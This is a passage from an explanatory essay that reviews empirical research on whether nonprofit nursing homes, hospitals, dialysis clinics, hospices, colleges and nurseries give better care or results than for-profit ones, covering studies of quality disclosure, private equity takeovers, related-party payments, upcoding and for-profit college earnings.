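This pattern is harder to explain away than an average gap between nonprofit and for-profit homes. Tax breaks could pay for more staff in every nonprofit home, but it isn't obvious why the benefit would go mainly to residents whose families know little. However, visits are only a rough measure of what a family knows. A son who comes every Sunday may also feed his father, and residents without visitors may be poorer or have worse dementia. If for-profit homes were less well equipped for dementia, the same pattern could appear without any home exploiting a family's ignorance.

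Weisbrod and Schlesinger (1986) used complaints to measure the care that families find hard to see. Lu, in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, reports that they found only religious nonprofits less likely than for-profits to take advantage of what families didn't know. Secular nonprofits are under the same legal bar, so if the finding is right, the bar was not enough without something else, perhaps the motives of the people in charge, as the founder's model would predict.

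Nonprofits could also improve care in homes they don't run. Ronald and colleagues report that in regions where public and nonprofit homes dominate, quality is generally better throughout, including in the for-profits. One possible reason is that the for-profits have to meet a higher local standard to attract residents. For-profits seem to influence nonprofits too, since some nonprofits surrounded by for-profits focus on revenue at the expense of care. If neighboring homes affect one another, comparing homes in the same town understates what nonprofits contribute. But regions with many nonprofits may also be richer or have stricter inspectors, and it is hard to separate those effects from the effect of nonprofits in a regional comparison.

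### When some of the care becomes public

In April 2002, the federal agency that runs Medicare began publishing a few quality measures for each nursing home in six states, and in November it extended the policy nationwide. The measures included how many residents stayed in bed all day and how many had bladder or bowel problems. Other parts of care remained much harder for families to compare. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that homes improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. There was no evidence that homes cut staff or other resources, so they had probably shifted effort from the unpublished parts of care to the published ones.

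Lu later tested whether nonprofits resisted this temptation. Inspectors visited homes at different times of the year, so some homes in the six states were inspected before publication began and others after. Lu measured the change between the two groups, subtracted the change in states without the policy, and compared the results for 1,035 nonprofit and 4,244 for-profit homes.

Across nonprofit and for-profit homes together, the share of residents with bladder or bowel problems fell by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.6%. But inspectors found about 1.2 more deficiencies per visit, mostly in residents' quality of life and administration, areas the published scores left out. Lu found no significant difference between the two types of home in any of these changes, though nonprofits had fewer deficiencies overall.

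Lu takes the equal response as evidence against the contract failure theory, on which nonprofits should react less because they had less reason to skimp on hidden care. But an equal response may be compatible with the theory, because it also occurs in the simplified founder's model from the previous section. Suppose families can now see quality and will pay 1 more for each extra unit. The for-profit founder raises quality from 1 to 2, and the nonprofit founder from 2 to 3. The nonprofit founder gives half weight to both the extra revenue and the extra cost, so she responds just as strongly. If the improvement takes staff away from hidden care, hidden care should also suffer equally in both homes.

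On this reading, nonprofit homes can be better on average and still respond to financial incentives, which is roughly what Lu observed. The result suggests that nonprofit managers did not protect hidden care when the rewards changed. A family that chose a nonprofit in 2002 because it trusted the home with things it couldn't check might have seen the published scores rise while those things got worse, though it may still have been better off than in a for-profit home. Lu also cautions that the shift may have helped residents overall, if the published measures were the ones that mattered most to their health.

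Nonprofits that received a larger share of their revenue from donations were more likely to do worse on the unpublished measures, perhaps because donors read the published scores too. Only 542 of the nonprofits reported their donations, which averaged around 2% of revenue, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it suggests that a board full of donors is a poor safeguard for care that the donors can't see.

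### Owners with more to gain

Private equity takeovers strengthen an owner's incentive to make a profit. The firms typically buy a company with a large loan that the company must repay, and hope to sell it at a profit within three to seven years. The fund's managers usually keep a fifth of the gain. If the profit motive harms residents, care should get worse when a private equity firm buys a nursing home that was already run for profit.

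Gupta and colleagues studied 1,674 homes that private equity firms bought in 128 deals, using the records of 4.2 million Medicare patients on short stays. They compared changes in patients' outcomes at these homes with changes at other for-profit homes. About one patient in six dies during the stay or in the 90 days after it. In a simple version of the comparison, the death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%, after a purchase.

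That figure was probably too low, because the homes admitted healthier patients after the sale. When Gupta and colleagues used distance to correct for this, much as Grabowski and colleagues had done, the increase was 11%, or nearly two extra deaths for every 100 patients. Nursing assistants, who do most of the washing, lifting and feeding, spent 3% less time per patient per day, though the homes employed more registered nurses. The extra deaths were mainly among relatively healthy patients, who may depend more on the assistants. Medicare also paid more, with bills 8% higher in the estimates that use distance.

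These effects are large, but the two methods don't always agree. The simple comparison shows an 8.5% increase in pressure ulcers, while the distance method shows none. Gupta and colleagues also cite an Ohio study of long-stay residents that used a similar distance method and found little sign of worse care after private equity purchases, but it didn't cover deaths. Some patients seem to have benefited slightly from the change of owner.

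It is also unclear how much of the harm comes from the desire for profit and how much from the debt. Interest payments more than tripled after the purchases, and quality fell mainly in homes with heavier financial liabilities. A nonprofit that borrowed as much might have to cut its night shift too. *Nursing home finances associated with real estate investment trust and private equity* found that wages fell by 8% after private equity investment but rose by 3% after investment by real estate trusts, which also want a return. Because Gupta and colleagues left out nonprofits, their results don't show whether a nonprofit is better than a for-profit home with an ordinary local owner.

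Ronald and colleagues describe a study of 952 for-profit homes in California that is slightly more relevant to ordinary owners. Inspectors found more serious deficiencies in the most profitable group of homes than in any of the three less profitable groups. This fits the idea that some owners earn more by skimping on care, though a comparison at one point in time can't establish it.

### Payments to related companies

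The previous section described a manager who gets around the bar on profits by having the home buy linen from her own company at a high price. Many real nursing homes have similar arrangements. Gandhi and Olenski (2024), in *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care*, studied them in Illinois, which has long required nursing homes to report payments to companies with the same owners. Typically, the owner sells the building to another company he owns and has the home rent it back. The residents stay in the same rooms, but the home's property costs rise by an average of $1,744 per bed each year. Switching to a management company with the same owner adds another $1,124.

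In a version revised in September 2025, Gandhi and Olenski estimate that these payments hid 68% of the industry's profits in 2019. Nursing homes report an average margin of 0.13% to the federal government, which would make a for-profit home hard to distinguish from a nonprofit. If homes had spent all the hidden profit on registered nurses, each resident would have received about 14 more minutes of the nurses' time a day, in addition to the existing 41 or so. Gandhi and Olenski don't suggest that homes could or should spend it all that way, but the figure gives some idea of how much an owner can gain by spending less on care.

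A nonprofit's director could use the same arrangement: own the building and collect the nonprofit's profit as rent. Gandhi and Olenski note accusations of this kind against nonprofit hospitals. KFF Health News found such related companies more common among for-profit nursing homes than among nonprofits. The legal bar may therefore have some effect, but a family can't assume that every nonprofit home keeps its money.

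It is less clear whether these payments harm residents. KFF Health News found that for-profit homes with related companies had 4% fewer staff than independent for-profits and 24% more substantiated complaints. Gandhi and Olenski followed homes as they started making the payments and found little evidence that care changed. Their comparison is better evidence of the payments' effect, because owners who use related companies may have run their homes differently all along. For example, an owner could cut the night shift first and set up a landlord company later to hide the savings.

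### How much homes differ within each form

*Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) compared all 10,168 German nursing homes using official audits. For-profit homes did worse in five of six categories of quality, but they also charged about 10% less, and the lower price may explain some of the difference. The finding therefore doesn't resolve Hansmann's later doubts, which concerned nonprofits and for-profits that charge similar prices.

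Ownership and price together explained only about 3% of the variation in quality among the German homes. If the scores followed a bell curve and ownership accounted for the full 3%, a random nonprofit home would score higher than a random for-profit one about 60 times in 100, so a family that chose between two homes by legal form alone would still often pick the worse one.

In Sweden, choosing a nonprofit home over a for-profit one might be no better than choosing at random. *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no statistically significant difference between the two, either in resources such as staffing or in how they delivered care. Most privately run homes there operate in publicly owned buildings, and local authorities may leave both kinds of operator less room to differ. The gap between nonprofit and for-profit homes in the United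 States may therefore depend partly on American rules and payments.

The differences between individual homes can be large. NBER's *Nursing Home Quality Varies between and within Markets* describes research on how quickly American homes get patients well enough to leave. A home at the 90th percentile can do it about a week sooner than one at the 10th, and the differences are sizable even among homes in the same area. *Demand for Quality in the Presence of Information Frictions* (Cheng 2023) also found substantial differences between homes in California, including in how many residents died within 90 days, but families' choices responded very little to them. Knowing which homes are good would probably help a family more than knowing which are nonprofit, but the legal form is much easier to find out.

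## Do nonprofit hospitals, dialysis clinics and hospices behave differently?

More people look out for a hospital patient than for a nursing home resident. Her surgeon may be able to send future patients elsewhere, accreditors inspect the wards, and insurers review the bills. She usually goes home within days and can tell people what happened. If the nonprofit form mainly makes up for missing checks, nonprofit and for-profit hospitals should differ less than nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes do, and the remaining differences should be in conduct that doctors, accreditors and insurers can't easily see.

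### Deaths and quality of care

Devereaux and colleagues (2002) pooled 15 studies of death rates in American hospitals. Patients at for-profit hospitals were 2% more likely to die, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 3.8%. If 50 of every 1,000 patients die at a nonprofit hospital, about 51 would die at a for-profit one.

Those studies covered about 26,000 hospitals, several times as many as the United States has, so the same hospitals must appear repeatedly. Treating studies of the same hospitals in the same years as independent evidence makes the answer look more certain than it is. Eggleston and colleagues (2008) reviewed 31 studies and found that the pooled result depended on which studies they included and how much the hospitals overlapped. The apparent effect of ownership also varied with the data source, period and region. The 2% is therefore a fair summary of the studies that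 Devereaux and colleagues pooled, but an unreliable estimate for hospitals in other places or later years.

*Does Ownership Matter?* (Herrera, Rada and colleagues, 2014) summarized systematic reviews. For-profits had higher death rates and received higher payments, but differences in other aspects of quality were unclear, and most of the reviews were weak.

Even death rates can mislead if researchers count only deaths in the hospital. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that 6.26% of heart attack patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals, compared with 6.53% at nonprofits. But patients from for-profit hospitals were more likely to be readmitted to a hospital within 30 days. A hospital can lower its death count by discharging patients early, because some of them will die elsewhere.

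*Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025) avoids this problem by using deaths and readmissions within 30 days, adjusted for how ill the patients were. It combines these with patient satisfaction into an index on which the average hospital scores about zero. Nonprofits average 0.08 and for-profits –0.29, a gap of more than a third of a standard deviation. These averages don't adjust for hospital location or size, which may explain part of the gap.

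Nurses can see things that patients miss. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said staffing was unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits, which is still a majority. The for-profits were less often large or major teaching hospitals, which may account for some of the difference.

### Billing for sicker patients

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed price per admission, based on the patient's diagnosis. Pneumonia is often hard to tell from certain other respiratory infections, but in the 1990s Medicare paid about $2,000 more for those infections. Recording the better-paid diagnosis when the evidence doesn't support it is called upcoding. The patient gets the same treatment either way. Medicare sees the code but not the patient, so it can't directly check the diagnosis, much like the daughter who can't see the night shift.

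*Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?* (Silverman and Skinner, 2001) measured how often hospitals put these patients in the most expensive category. Between 1989 and 1996, the share rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit status. For every 100 patients, the rise at for-profits brought in about $26,000 more than the rise at nonprofits. More careful record-keeping could explain some of the increase everywhere, but it is hard to see why patients would have become sicker fastest at the hospitals that converted.

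The converted hospitals offer some evidence that the form changes conduct, since their buildings and towns stayed the same, but buyers don't choose hospitals at random. *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control* (Dafny and Dranove, 2006) found that new for-profit managers were more likely to take over hospitals with more room to upcode. The 37 points may therefore reflect unusually large opportunities as well as the new managers' willingness to use them. Still, the old managers had left that money uncollected, as Hansmann's theory would predict.

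A later scheme shows how hospitals used such money. Medicare pays extra for patients whose treatment is exceptionally expensive. Suppose the fixed price for an operation is $10,000 and the hospital must absorb the next $20,000 of costs. Medicare then pays 80% of any costs above $30,000, so the hospital gets nothing extra for a patient who costs $25,000. But Medicare couldn't observe costs, so it estimated them from the hospital's list prices, using a ratio of costs to prices that was several years old. A hospital that suddenly doubled its list prices could make the same patient appear to cost $50,000 and collect another $16,000.

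*Turbocharging Profits?* (Gupta, La Forgia and Sacarny, 2024) studied 120 hospitals that exploited a Medicare payment loophole between 1998 and 2003, gaining an average of nearly $17 million in excess payments. For-profits were heavily overrepresented among them. The nonprofits spent most of the extra revenue on running the hospital, and their patients' death rates fell by about 3%. The for-profits moved all of it off the hospital's books, much of it to executives and shareholders, and their patients' death rates did not change.

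These results support Hansmann on both who takes the money and where it goes. But one company, Tenet, owned three-quarters of the for-profit hospitals involved, so the difference between for-profit and other hospitals may partly reflect Tenet's own behavior. The most extreme case in the data was a nonprofit in New Jersey.

### A subsidy for treating the poor

Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals looked much more alike when California made some poor patients profitable. In 1990, the state began paying a bonus to hospitals where uninsured and Medicaid patients accounted for at least 25% of costs. Hospitals received the bonus for each day they treated a Medicaid patient, so they still lost money on uninsured patients. A hospital just short of the threshold could gain about $3 million a year by attracting a few more poor patients.

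Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, followed where the patients went.

| Share of California's patients | Nonprofit | For-profit | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid, 1990 | 45.1% | 12.4% | 42.5% |
| Medicaid, 1995 | 55.8% | 14.9% | 29.3% |
| Uninsured, 1990 | 47.9% | 14.5% | 37.6% |
| Uninsured, 1995 | 41.5% | 10.5% | 48.0% |

For-profit and nonprofit hospitals both took on the newly profitable Medicaid patients and left more of the uninsured to public hospitals. Among hospitals above or near the threshold, for-profits gained about 540 extra Medicaid patients a year and nonprofits about 700, while public hospitals gained none. The difference between for-profits and nonprofits could be due to chance, but the estimates rule out a nonprofit gain more than about 110 patients a year below the for-profit gain.

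Duggan rejected the theory that nonprofits respond less to money because they can't pay out profits. This result would not contradict the simplified founder's model, and neither did Lu's finding on nursing homes. Duggan's version, however, also includes the manager's own effort. A manager who can't keep the extra revenue should be less willing to work hard for it, but the nonprofit managers in California showed no such reluctance.

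Duggan also found that for every $100 of bonus money hospitals received, nonprofits' net worth rose by $85 and for-profits' by $100, almost all of it in financial assets. Neither spent significantly more on care or equipment. Duggan concluded that nonprofit managers were no more altruistic than for-profit managers, but his data are too imprecise for that comparison. The 95% range for the difference runs from for-profits saving $89 less of each $100 than nonprofits to saving $119 more. The data do show that nonprofits saved most of the money.

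Tradeoffs' *How Charitable Are Nonprofit Hospitals* (2023) describes research suggesting that nonprofit hospitals' savings often only grow. Between 2012 and 2019, these hospitals' average profits rose by $16 million. They put $1.73 into cash reserves for each extra dollar of profit, but hospitals whose profits grew did not become more generous with free care. The savings could still pay for care later, but that is harder to believe if they only grow.

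### For-profit rivals and tight budgets

Nonprofits behave more like for-profits when they have for-profit neighbors. Silverman and Skinner found some evidence that nonprofits in heavily for-profit markets upcoded almost as often as the for-profits. In a follow-up on California, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, Duggan found that nonprofits in such markets also pursued the Medicaid bonus more aggressively. Horwitz and Nichols (2007), as summarized by the blog Healthcare Economist, found them less likely to offer unprofitable services such as HIV/AIDS treatment.

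Duggan found that differences in financial constraints did not explain the pattern in California, which counts against the explanation that for-profit rivals take the profitable patients and leave nonprofits with less money for anything else. He thought competition was the likelier cause, and found that nonprofits' governing boards differed between markets in a way that fits a shift toward profit. Some of the resemblance could also predate the arrival of for-profit chains, which may choose towns where every hospital already watches its finances closely.

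Tight budgets did matter in the list-price scheme. The hospitals that exploited it had suffered larger cuts in Medicare payments under a 1997 law, which seems to have led them to look for other revenue. The nonprofits among them may have spent the money because they had shortfalls to cover, whereas California's nonprofits could save theirs because it was an unexpected bonus.

Some hospitals can expect a government or another backer to cover their losses, which economists call a soft budget constraint. *Soft Budget Constraints and Ownership* accounted for this and found that for-profit hospitals dropped services for the poor more often and had higher death rates. A comparison that ignores who pays for losses may therefore miss part of the effect of ownership.

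### Dialysis and hospice

Dialysis clinics filter the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. In 2002, Medicare spent an average of $67,000 on each dialysis patient. A patient who receives a transplant no longer needs the clinic, so the clinic loses money by helping her get one.

*Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* followed people who began treatment between 1998 and 2003. Their risk of death was similar at both kinds of clinic, although some earlier research had found it higher at for-profits. Patients at for-profit clinics were less likely to be on the transplant waiting list. These comparisons can depend on what researchers adjust for. In *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations*, patients at nonprofit clinics were hospitalized 5% less often, but the difference disappeared after adjustments that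 included the clinic's region and the care patients had received before starting dialysis.

Eliason and colleagues (2020) have stronger evidence on the profit motive, because they compared clinics before and after a change of owner. They studied more than 1,200 independent clinics that large chains bought over 12 years. After a purchase, clinics gave higher doses of drugs that Medicare paid well for, replaced nurses with less skilled technicians and put fewer patients on the transplant list. Hospitalizations and deaths among patients also rose.

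Eliason and colleagues compared chains with independents, so their study doesn't isolate the effect of nonprofit status. They attributed the decline mainly to the chains' own practices and found that greater market power could not explain it. If an independent for-profit clinic can treat patients better than a chain does, families can't judge a clinic only by whether its owner may take profits.

Hospices complicate the case against for-profits. Medicare pays them by the day to care for people whom doctors expect to die within six months. People with dementia often live longer than that, which makes them profitable patients, and for-profit hospices are suspected of enrolling people who aren't dying. In *Dying or Lying?* (2023), Gruber and colleagues used the spread of for-profit hospices over 20 years to estimate the effect of enrolling more people with dementia. They found that Medicare saved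 money because hospice replaced other expensive care. They concluded that caps on hospice revenue and lawsuits against fraud can discourage admissions that would reduce spending.

Lower spending doesn't prove that the patients received good care, and a hospice that misstates a prognosis is still deceiving Medicare. But for-profit hospices expanded a service that seems to have been in short supply. Hansmann listed slow growth among the drawbacks of the nonprofit form, and it may be the most important drawback for a family with no hospice nearby.

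### When a hospital changes hands

The evidence from hospitals that changed ownership type is mixed. *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) found that patients' death rates rose one to two years after a hospital became for-profit, while profits rose markedly and staffing fell. The decline in quality was much smaller after that, and hospitals that became nonprofit showed no similar decline. The early harm could come from the new owners' incentives or from the disruption of a takeover, but disruption alone should also have hurt patients when hospitals became nonprofit.

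Sloan (2002), in *Hospital Ownership Conversions*, used different data and found no effect on deaths in the hospital, although more patients developed complications of pneumonia. Joynt and colleagues (2014) compared 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership with 631 similar ones that did not. The converted hospitals' finances generally improved, without a significant change in quality or in the share of poor and minority patients. Many hospitals convert because they are short of money, so the alternative to a for-profit owner may have been worse care or closure.

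Home health agencies, which send nurses to patients' homes, supply some of the data behind their own official star ratings. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care*, studied 294 agencies that changed owners. The agencies' ratings rose, especially at those that became for-profit, but staffing fell. Patients were also no less likely to go to a hospital or an emergency room, and those visits are recorded in Medicare's payment records rather than reported by the agencies. The new owners may have learned to raise their ratings without giving better care.

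As with nursing homes, the findings on private equity are less reassuring. Kannan and colleagues (2023) compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 259 similar hospitals. After the purchases, hospital-acquired complications, such as falls and infections, rose by about 25% relative to the other hospitals. Bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins, rose by 38% even though the hospitals inserted fewer of the lines. Looking only at deaths in the hospital would have missed this harm, because they fell slightly, perhaps because the patients were younger and the hospitals transferred more of them elsewhere.

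### Who supervises a nonprofit hospital

If nonprofits give somewhat better care on average, tighter board supervision is unlikely to be the reason. Lewellen and colleagues compared 21 large nonprofit hospital systems with 14 for-profit ones. The nonprofit boards averaged about 20 directors, compared with nine at the for-profits. Among directors without ties to their system, 25% at the nonprofits had worked in hospitals, compared with 47% at the for-profits. The typical for-profit director earned about $270,000 a year and held $594,000 in shares, while nonprofit directors usually received nothing.

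Nonprofit boards also reward their chief executives for profits rather than for what matters to patients. Lewellen and colleagues found that executives' pay rose with the hospital's profits but did not respond to quality or free care. In the founder's model, paying executives this way increases d, the value of a dollar of surplus to the manager, and so weakens the legal bar.

Shareholders of a badly run company can sell it to someone who will replace the managers. Nonprofit hospitals have no shareholders, but another hospital system can take control of them, and more of their executives and directors leave afterward. Hospital systems acquire about 4.8% of for-profit hospitals each year, and the rate for similar nonprofits is about two percentage points lower. The gap is wider among hospitals that are losing money. Providing poor care or little charity does not make a nonprofit more likely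 to be acquired.

Much of the protection comes from state governments, many of which must approve the takeover of a nonprofit. The gap in takeover rates between nonprofits and for-profits is 3.7 percentage points in states that require approval and 1.1 points in states that don't. Nonprofits close less often than for-profits overall, but financially weak nonprofits are more likely to close in states with stricter rules, perhaps because the rules deter buyers. Laws meant to protect a hospital's mission can therefore also shield managers who serve that mission badly.

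### Do other watchers make the form less important?

Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals responded alike to California's Medicaid bonus. The state wanted hospitals to admit Medicaid patients and could count them, so a hospital that admitted more was cheating nobody. For-profits took more advantage than nonprofits of upcoding and inflated list prices, where Medicare could not see what it was paying for. This is roughly the pattern Hansmann's theory predicts, although nonprofits with for-profit neighbors fit it poorly.

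Medicare was watching hospitals throughout those years. In a 2025 appendix to their paper, Gupta, La Forgia and Sacarny report that commenters warned the agency in 1988 that hospitals might raise their prices to collect more for expensive patients. Officials replied that other insurers and later corrections would limit the problem. When the payments surged, the agency more than tripled the amount that hospitals had to absorb, without realizing that inflated prices were the cause. Whistleblowers inside the hospitals eventually helped expose the scheme. Upcoding for pneumonia also dropped significantly after 1996, which Silverman and Skinner attribute to lawsuits and bad publicity.

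Legal form probably matters less where others watch, but only if they can check what a producer gains by hiding. Doctors, accreditors and a very large insurer were in a position to watch hospitals, yet for several years none of them stopped some hospitals from charging Medicare for nonexistent costs. Nonprofit status made a hospital less likely to do this, but Medicare still needed insiders to tell it which hospitals had.

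## Do nonprofit colleges, schools and nurseries serve students better?

Someone choosing a college often has little more to go on than a website, a recruiter and perhaps a cousin who went there, whereas a hospital patient can rely on a surgeon and an insurer who know something about hospitals. Suppose a woman pays for a nine-month course to become a medical assistant. She will soon know whether the teachers turn up and explain things well, but she may wait years to find out whether she gets the better job she is paying for. Even then, she can't easily tell how much difference the course made, because she might have found the same job without it, or a recession might have kept her from finding one.

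Many students eventually form a view of what they bought, but too late to take their money to another college. A student who decides that her course was a waste of money is unlikely to need another, so the college loses no repeat business. *The For-Profit Postsecondary School Sector* (Deming, Goldin and Katz, 2012) reports that 65% of students who started at for-profit colleges later said their education was worth the cost, compared with just over 80% of students who started elsewhere.

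A college could in principle charge according to results. Nurseries don't, Mocan (2002) explains in *The Market for Child Care*, because the results are hard to observe and arrive long after the parents have paid. Results also depend on the child and, Hansmann adds, on the other children, since classmates affect what a pupil learns. A school that attracts able pupils can therefore look good even if it teaches badly.

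### Completion, debt and earnings

Deming and colleagues used a survey that followed about 16,700 new students from 2003–04 to 2009, including 1,950 who started at for-profit colleges. The for-profit students were more often poor, older or from minority groups, so the researchers used two statistical methods to compare them with similar students elsewhere. The last column gives the range of the two estimates.

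| Outcome | For-profit | Two-year public and nonprofit | Four-year public and nonprofit | Gap between similar students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished a certificate | 54% | 42% | – | 5 to 9 points higher at for-profits |
| Finished a bachelor's degree | 26% | – | 66% | 12 to 19 points lower |
| Defaulted, among borrowers | 19% | 6% | 4% | 7 to 8 points higher |
| Neither working nor studying in 2009 | 24% | 13% | 11% | 5 to 6 points higher |
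| Average earnings in 2009, if no longer studying | $19,950 | $24,795 | $28,613 | About $1,800 to $1,900 lower |

For-profit colleges did relatively well at getting students to finish short courses, though the lower estimate of that advantage could be due to chance. Their deficit in bachelor's degrees shrank to about 5 points when they were compared with colleges that admit nearly everyone. The earnings gap came largely from students without jobs, and those with jobs earned only slightly less.

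Larger debts don't fully explain why students from for-profit colleges default more often. Among students who had borrowed less than $2,500, 20% of those from for-profits defaulted, compared with 12% of those from public two-year colleges (community colleges). Something the survey didn't record, such as help from parents, could still account for part of the difference.

Cellini and Turner's *Gainfully Employed?* (2016) had better data on earnings. Their 2018 revision used tax records for more than 840,000 students who left for-profit certificate programs between 2006 and 2008. Where they could, they matched each student with a public college student of the same sex and age group who had studied the same field in the same area and earned about as much beforehand. They then compared how each person's earnings changed.

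The public college students earned $1,069 a year more after their courses than before, while the for-profit students earned about $1,075 less, a difference of $2,144 a year. Both groups were looking for work around the time of the Great Recession, which may be why a course could appear to reduce earnings. Comparing the groups removes the recession's effect if it affected both equally. The for-profit students also paid more in tuition, about $8,100 on average compared with $720 at the public colleges.

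Many of these students might otherwise have skipped college. They earned $356 a year more than similar young people who didn't attend, a difference that chance could explain. Cellini and Turner calculate that even if the gain lasted 35 years, it would be worth about $5,800 in today's money, while the average student would repay about $7,000 in loans and interest. Men gained $1,356 a year, enough to cover their debts, but 70% of the students were women, who gained virtually nothing.

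### What employers make of the degree

For *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market* (2016), Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues sent about 10,500 fictitious résumés in 2014 to employers advertising business and health jobs in five large American metropolitan areas. They assigned the colleges at random, so that differences in who chooses which college would not affect the results, and counted how many applicants received a personal reply.

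For business jobs that required a bachelor's degree, 9.1% of applicants from the less selective public universities got a reply. The rate was about 2 points lower for applicants from for-profits, and the gap was concentrated among the big online colleges. For health jobs that didn't require a certificate, 8.9% of applicants with a public college certificate got a reply, and the rate was 5 points lower for those with a for-profit certificate, who seemed to do no better than applicants with none. However, a similar experiment by Darolia and colleagues found no gap for such jobs.

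There was also no significant gap for health jobs that required a license as well as a certificate, such as pharmacy technician. Perhaps employers who can rely on a licensing exam don't need to rely on the college's name. In that case an outside check would be taking the place of trust in an institution, but the estimate is imprecise. The reply rate for applicants from for-profits could have been anywhere from 2.4 percentage points lower to 1.3 points higher, on a base of 5.6%.

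Employers may also have judged the kind of person who attends a for-profit college rather than the teaching there. That explanation is less convincing for business jobs, because applicants from selective public universities did no better overall for those jobs than applicants from less selective ones.

All three studies rely heavily on public colleges for comparison. Besides being barred from paying out profits, public colleges answer to a state government and receive tax money. This subsidy explains much of the difference in tuition, but Deming and colleagues cite an estimate that educating a student costs about 60% more at a for-profit even after counting the subsidy. Public colleges therefore don't seem to do better simply because they have more to spend.

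Research by Caroline Hoxby, which Cellini and Turner describe, comes closer to testing the nonprofit form. Among students of traditional age who had taken college entrance exams, for-profits added less to earnings than public or nonprofit colleges did. But results also differed among for-profits, even though the owners of all of them may keep the profits. Students at for-profit chains fell about $2,400 a year behind their public college matches, while those at independent for-profits fell about $1,200 behind.

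### Paying colleges to enroll students

Federal grants and loans provide about 70% of the revenue of for-profit colleges, and the law allows up to 90%. When a student enrolls with a federal loan, the college gets its tuition and the student owes the government. If she can't find work and defaults, she and the taxpayers bear the loss, while the college keeps her tuition.

This arrangement rewards recruiting. In their 2012 article, Deming and colleagues cite government investigators who found some for-profits using highly aggressive and even borderline fraudulent methods to sign up students. The arrangement may also raise prices. For-profits that take federal aid charge more than those that don't, by roughly the amount of aid per student. Nonprofit colleges can receive the same aid, and their managers may also want more students, to pay for salaries, buildings and growth.

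The government has tried several times to make aid depend on results. Cellini and Turner report that when it sanctioned some for-profit colleges in the 1990s, enrollment at those colleges fell and local public colleges gained about as many students. The sanctions seem to have moved students to other colleges rather than out of education.

In 2014, the Obama administration issued a "gainful employment" rule, which threatened to cut off aid to career programs whose graduates had too much debt for their incomes. The limits for loan payments were 12% of income and 30% of discretionary income, the part left after basic living costs. When the government published the first results in 2017, more than 800 programs had failed, 98% of them at for-profits. That figure overstates the contrast with public and nonprofit colleges, because the rule covered nearly every for-profit program but exempted most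 degree programs elsewhere. The first Trump administration repealed the rule in 2019, before any program had lost aid under it.

The Biden administration brought back a debt test in 2023 and added an earnings test. In July 2025, Congress passed a broader earnings test, which applies from July 2026 to degree programs at for-profit, nonprofit and public colleges. An undergraduate program fails if its typical working graduate earns less, four years after finishing, than a typical young worker with only a high school diploma. A program that fails in two out of three years loses access to federal loans.

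The new test is based on colleges' results instead of their legal form, but it has large gaps. It doesn't count debt, so a program can pass even if loan payments use up its graduates' entire earnings gain. It also excludes dropouts, and the 2025 law left out undergraduate certificates, the programs for which Cellini and Turner found such poor results.

### Parents and nurseries

In 1990, nonprofits provided 56% of places in American day care centers, compared with 23% in nursing homes a few years earlier. Hansmann's original theory predicts the opposite, because parents drop off and collect their children every day, which should make a nursery easier to judge than a nursing home. Hansmann suggests that the legal bar on distributing profits has little effect on a small nursery. Most of its income goes on wages, including the director's own, so she can take the surplus from a good year as a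 raise. She may choose the nonprofit form because she gives up little and it brings tax advantages or attracts parents.

Mocan (2006), in *Can consumers detect lemons?*, tested how well parents can judge a nursery. In 1993, trained observers spent a day at each of 400 nurseries, about half of them for-profit, in four states. They rated classrooms from 1 to 7 on such things as meals, naps and how staff talked to the children. About 3,500 parents rated their own child's classroom on the same questions. On the 19 questions worded alike for infants and older children, parents' ratings averaged 5.5 and observers' 4.3. For meals and snacks, the averages were 5.1 and 3.8.

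High ratings don't by themselves prove that parents were fooled, because parents who all added a point would still know which nurseries were better. Mocan allowed for this and found that parents' ratings followed the observers' to some extent, but that parents didn't use all the information available to them. They mistook some features of a center for signs of quality and missed real ones. Parents did care about what the observers measured, since most called nearly every item very important for their child.

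Parents might reasonably notice a clean reception area and take it as a sign of good care. Mocan found some indication that nonprofits with very clean reception areas gave worse care in ways that parents find hard to see. The nonprofit form should discourage this behavior.

In the same data, nonprofit and for-profit centers provided similar quality on average and responded similarly to costs and prices. Mocan concluded that nonprofits offered no remedy for parents' lack of information. Nonprofits paid their staff substantially more, so some of what an owner might have taken as profit may have gone to employees without noticeably improving care. Hansmann reports that other surveys found nonprofit nurseries better on average, but also more expensive. At the same income per child, for-profits seemed to do as well.

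In a 2016 national poll cited by The New Republic, 88% of families with young children called their child care very good or excellent, but trained observers rate most American programs as only fair. The parents in the San Francisco survey who found quality easy to judge may have been just as mistaken.

### A lottery for school places

Charter schools, which are publicly funded but operate outside the ordinary school system, offer a cleaner test of whether a profit motive harms pupils. A nonprofit board often holds the charter and hires a company to run the school. When too many children apply, the school draws lots, so researchers can compare children who won a place with those who didn't, whose parents were on average just as keen.

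*Estimating the Effects of a Large For-Profit Charter School Operator* (Dynarski, Hubbard and colleagues, 2018) used such lotteries to study Michigan schools run by the company National Heritage Academies. Each extra year at one of these schools raised math scores by 0.04 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Effects on other outcomes were smaller and could be due to chance. The gains were concentrated among children who weren't poor and lived outside cities.

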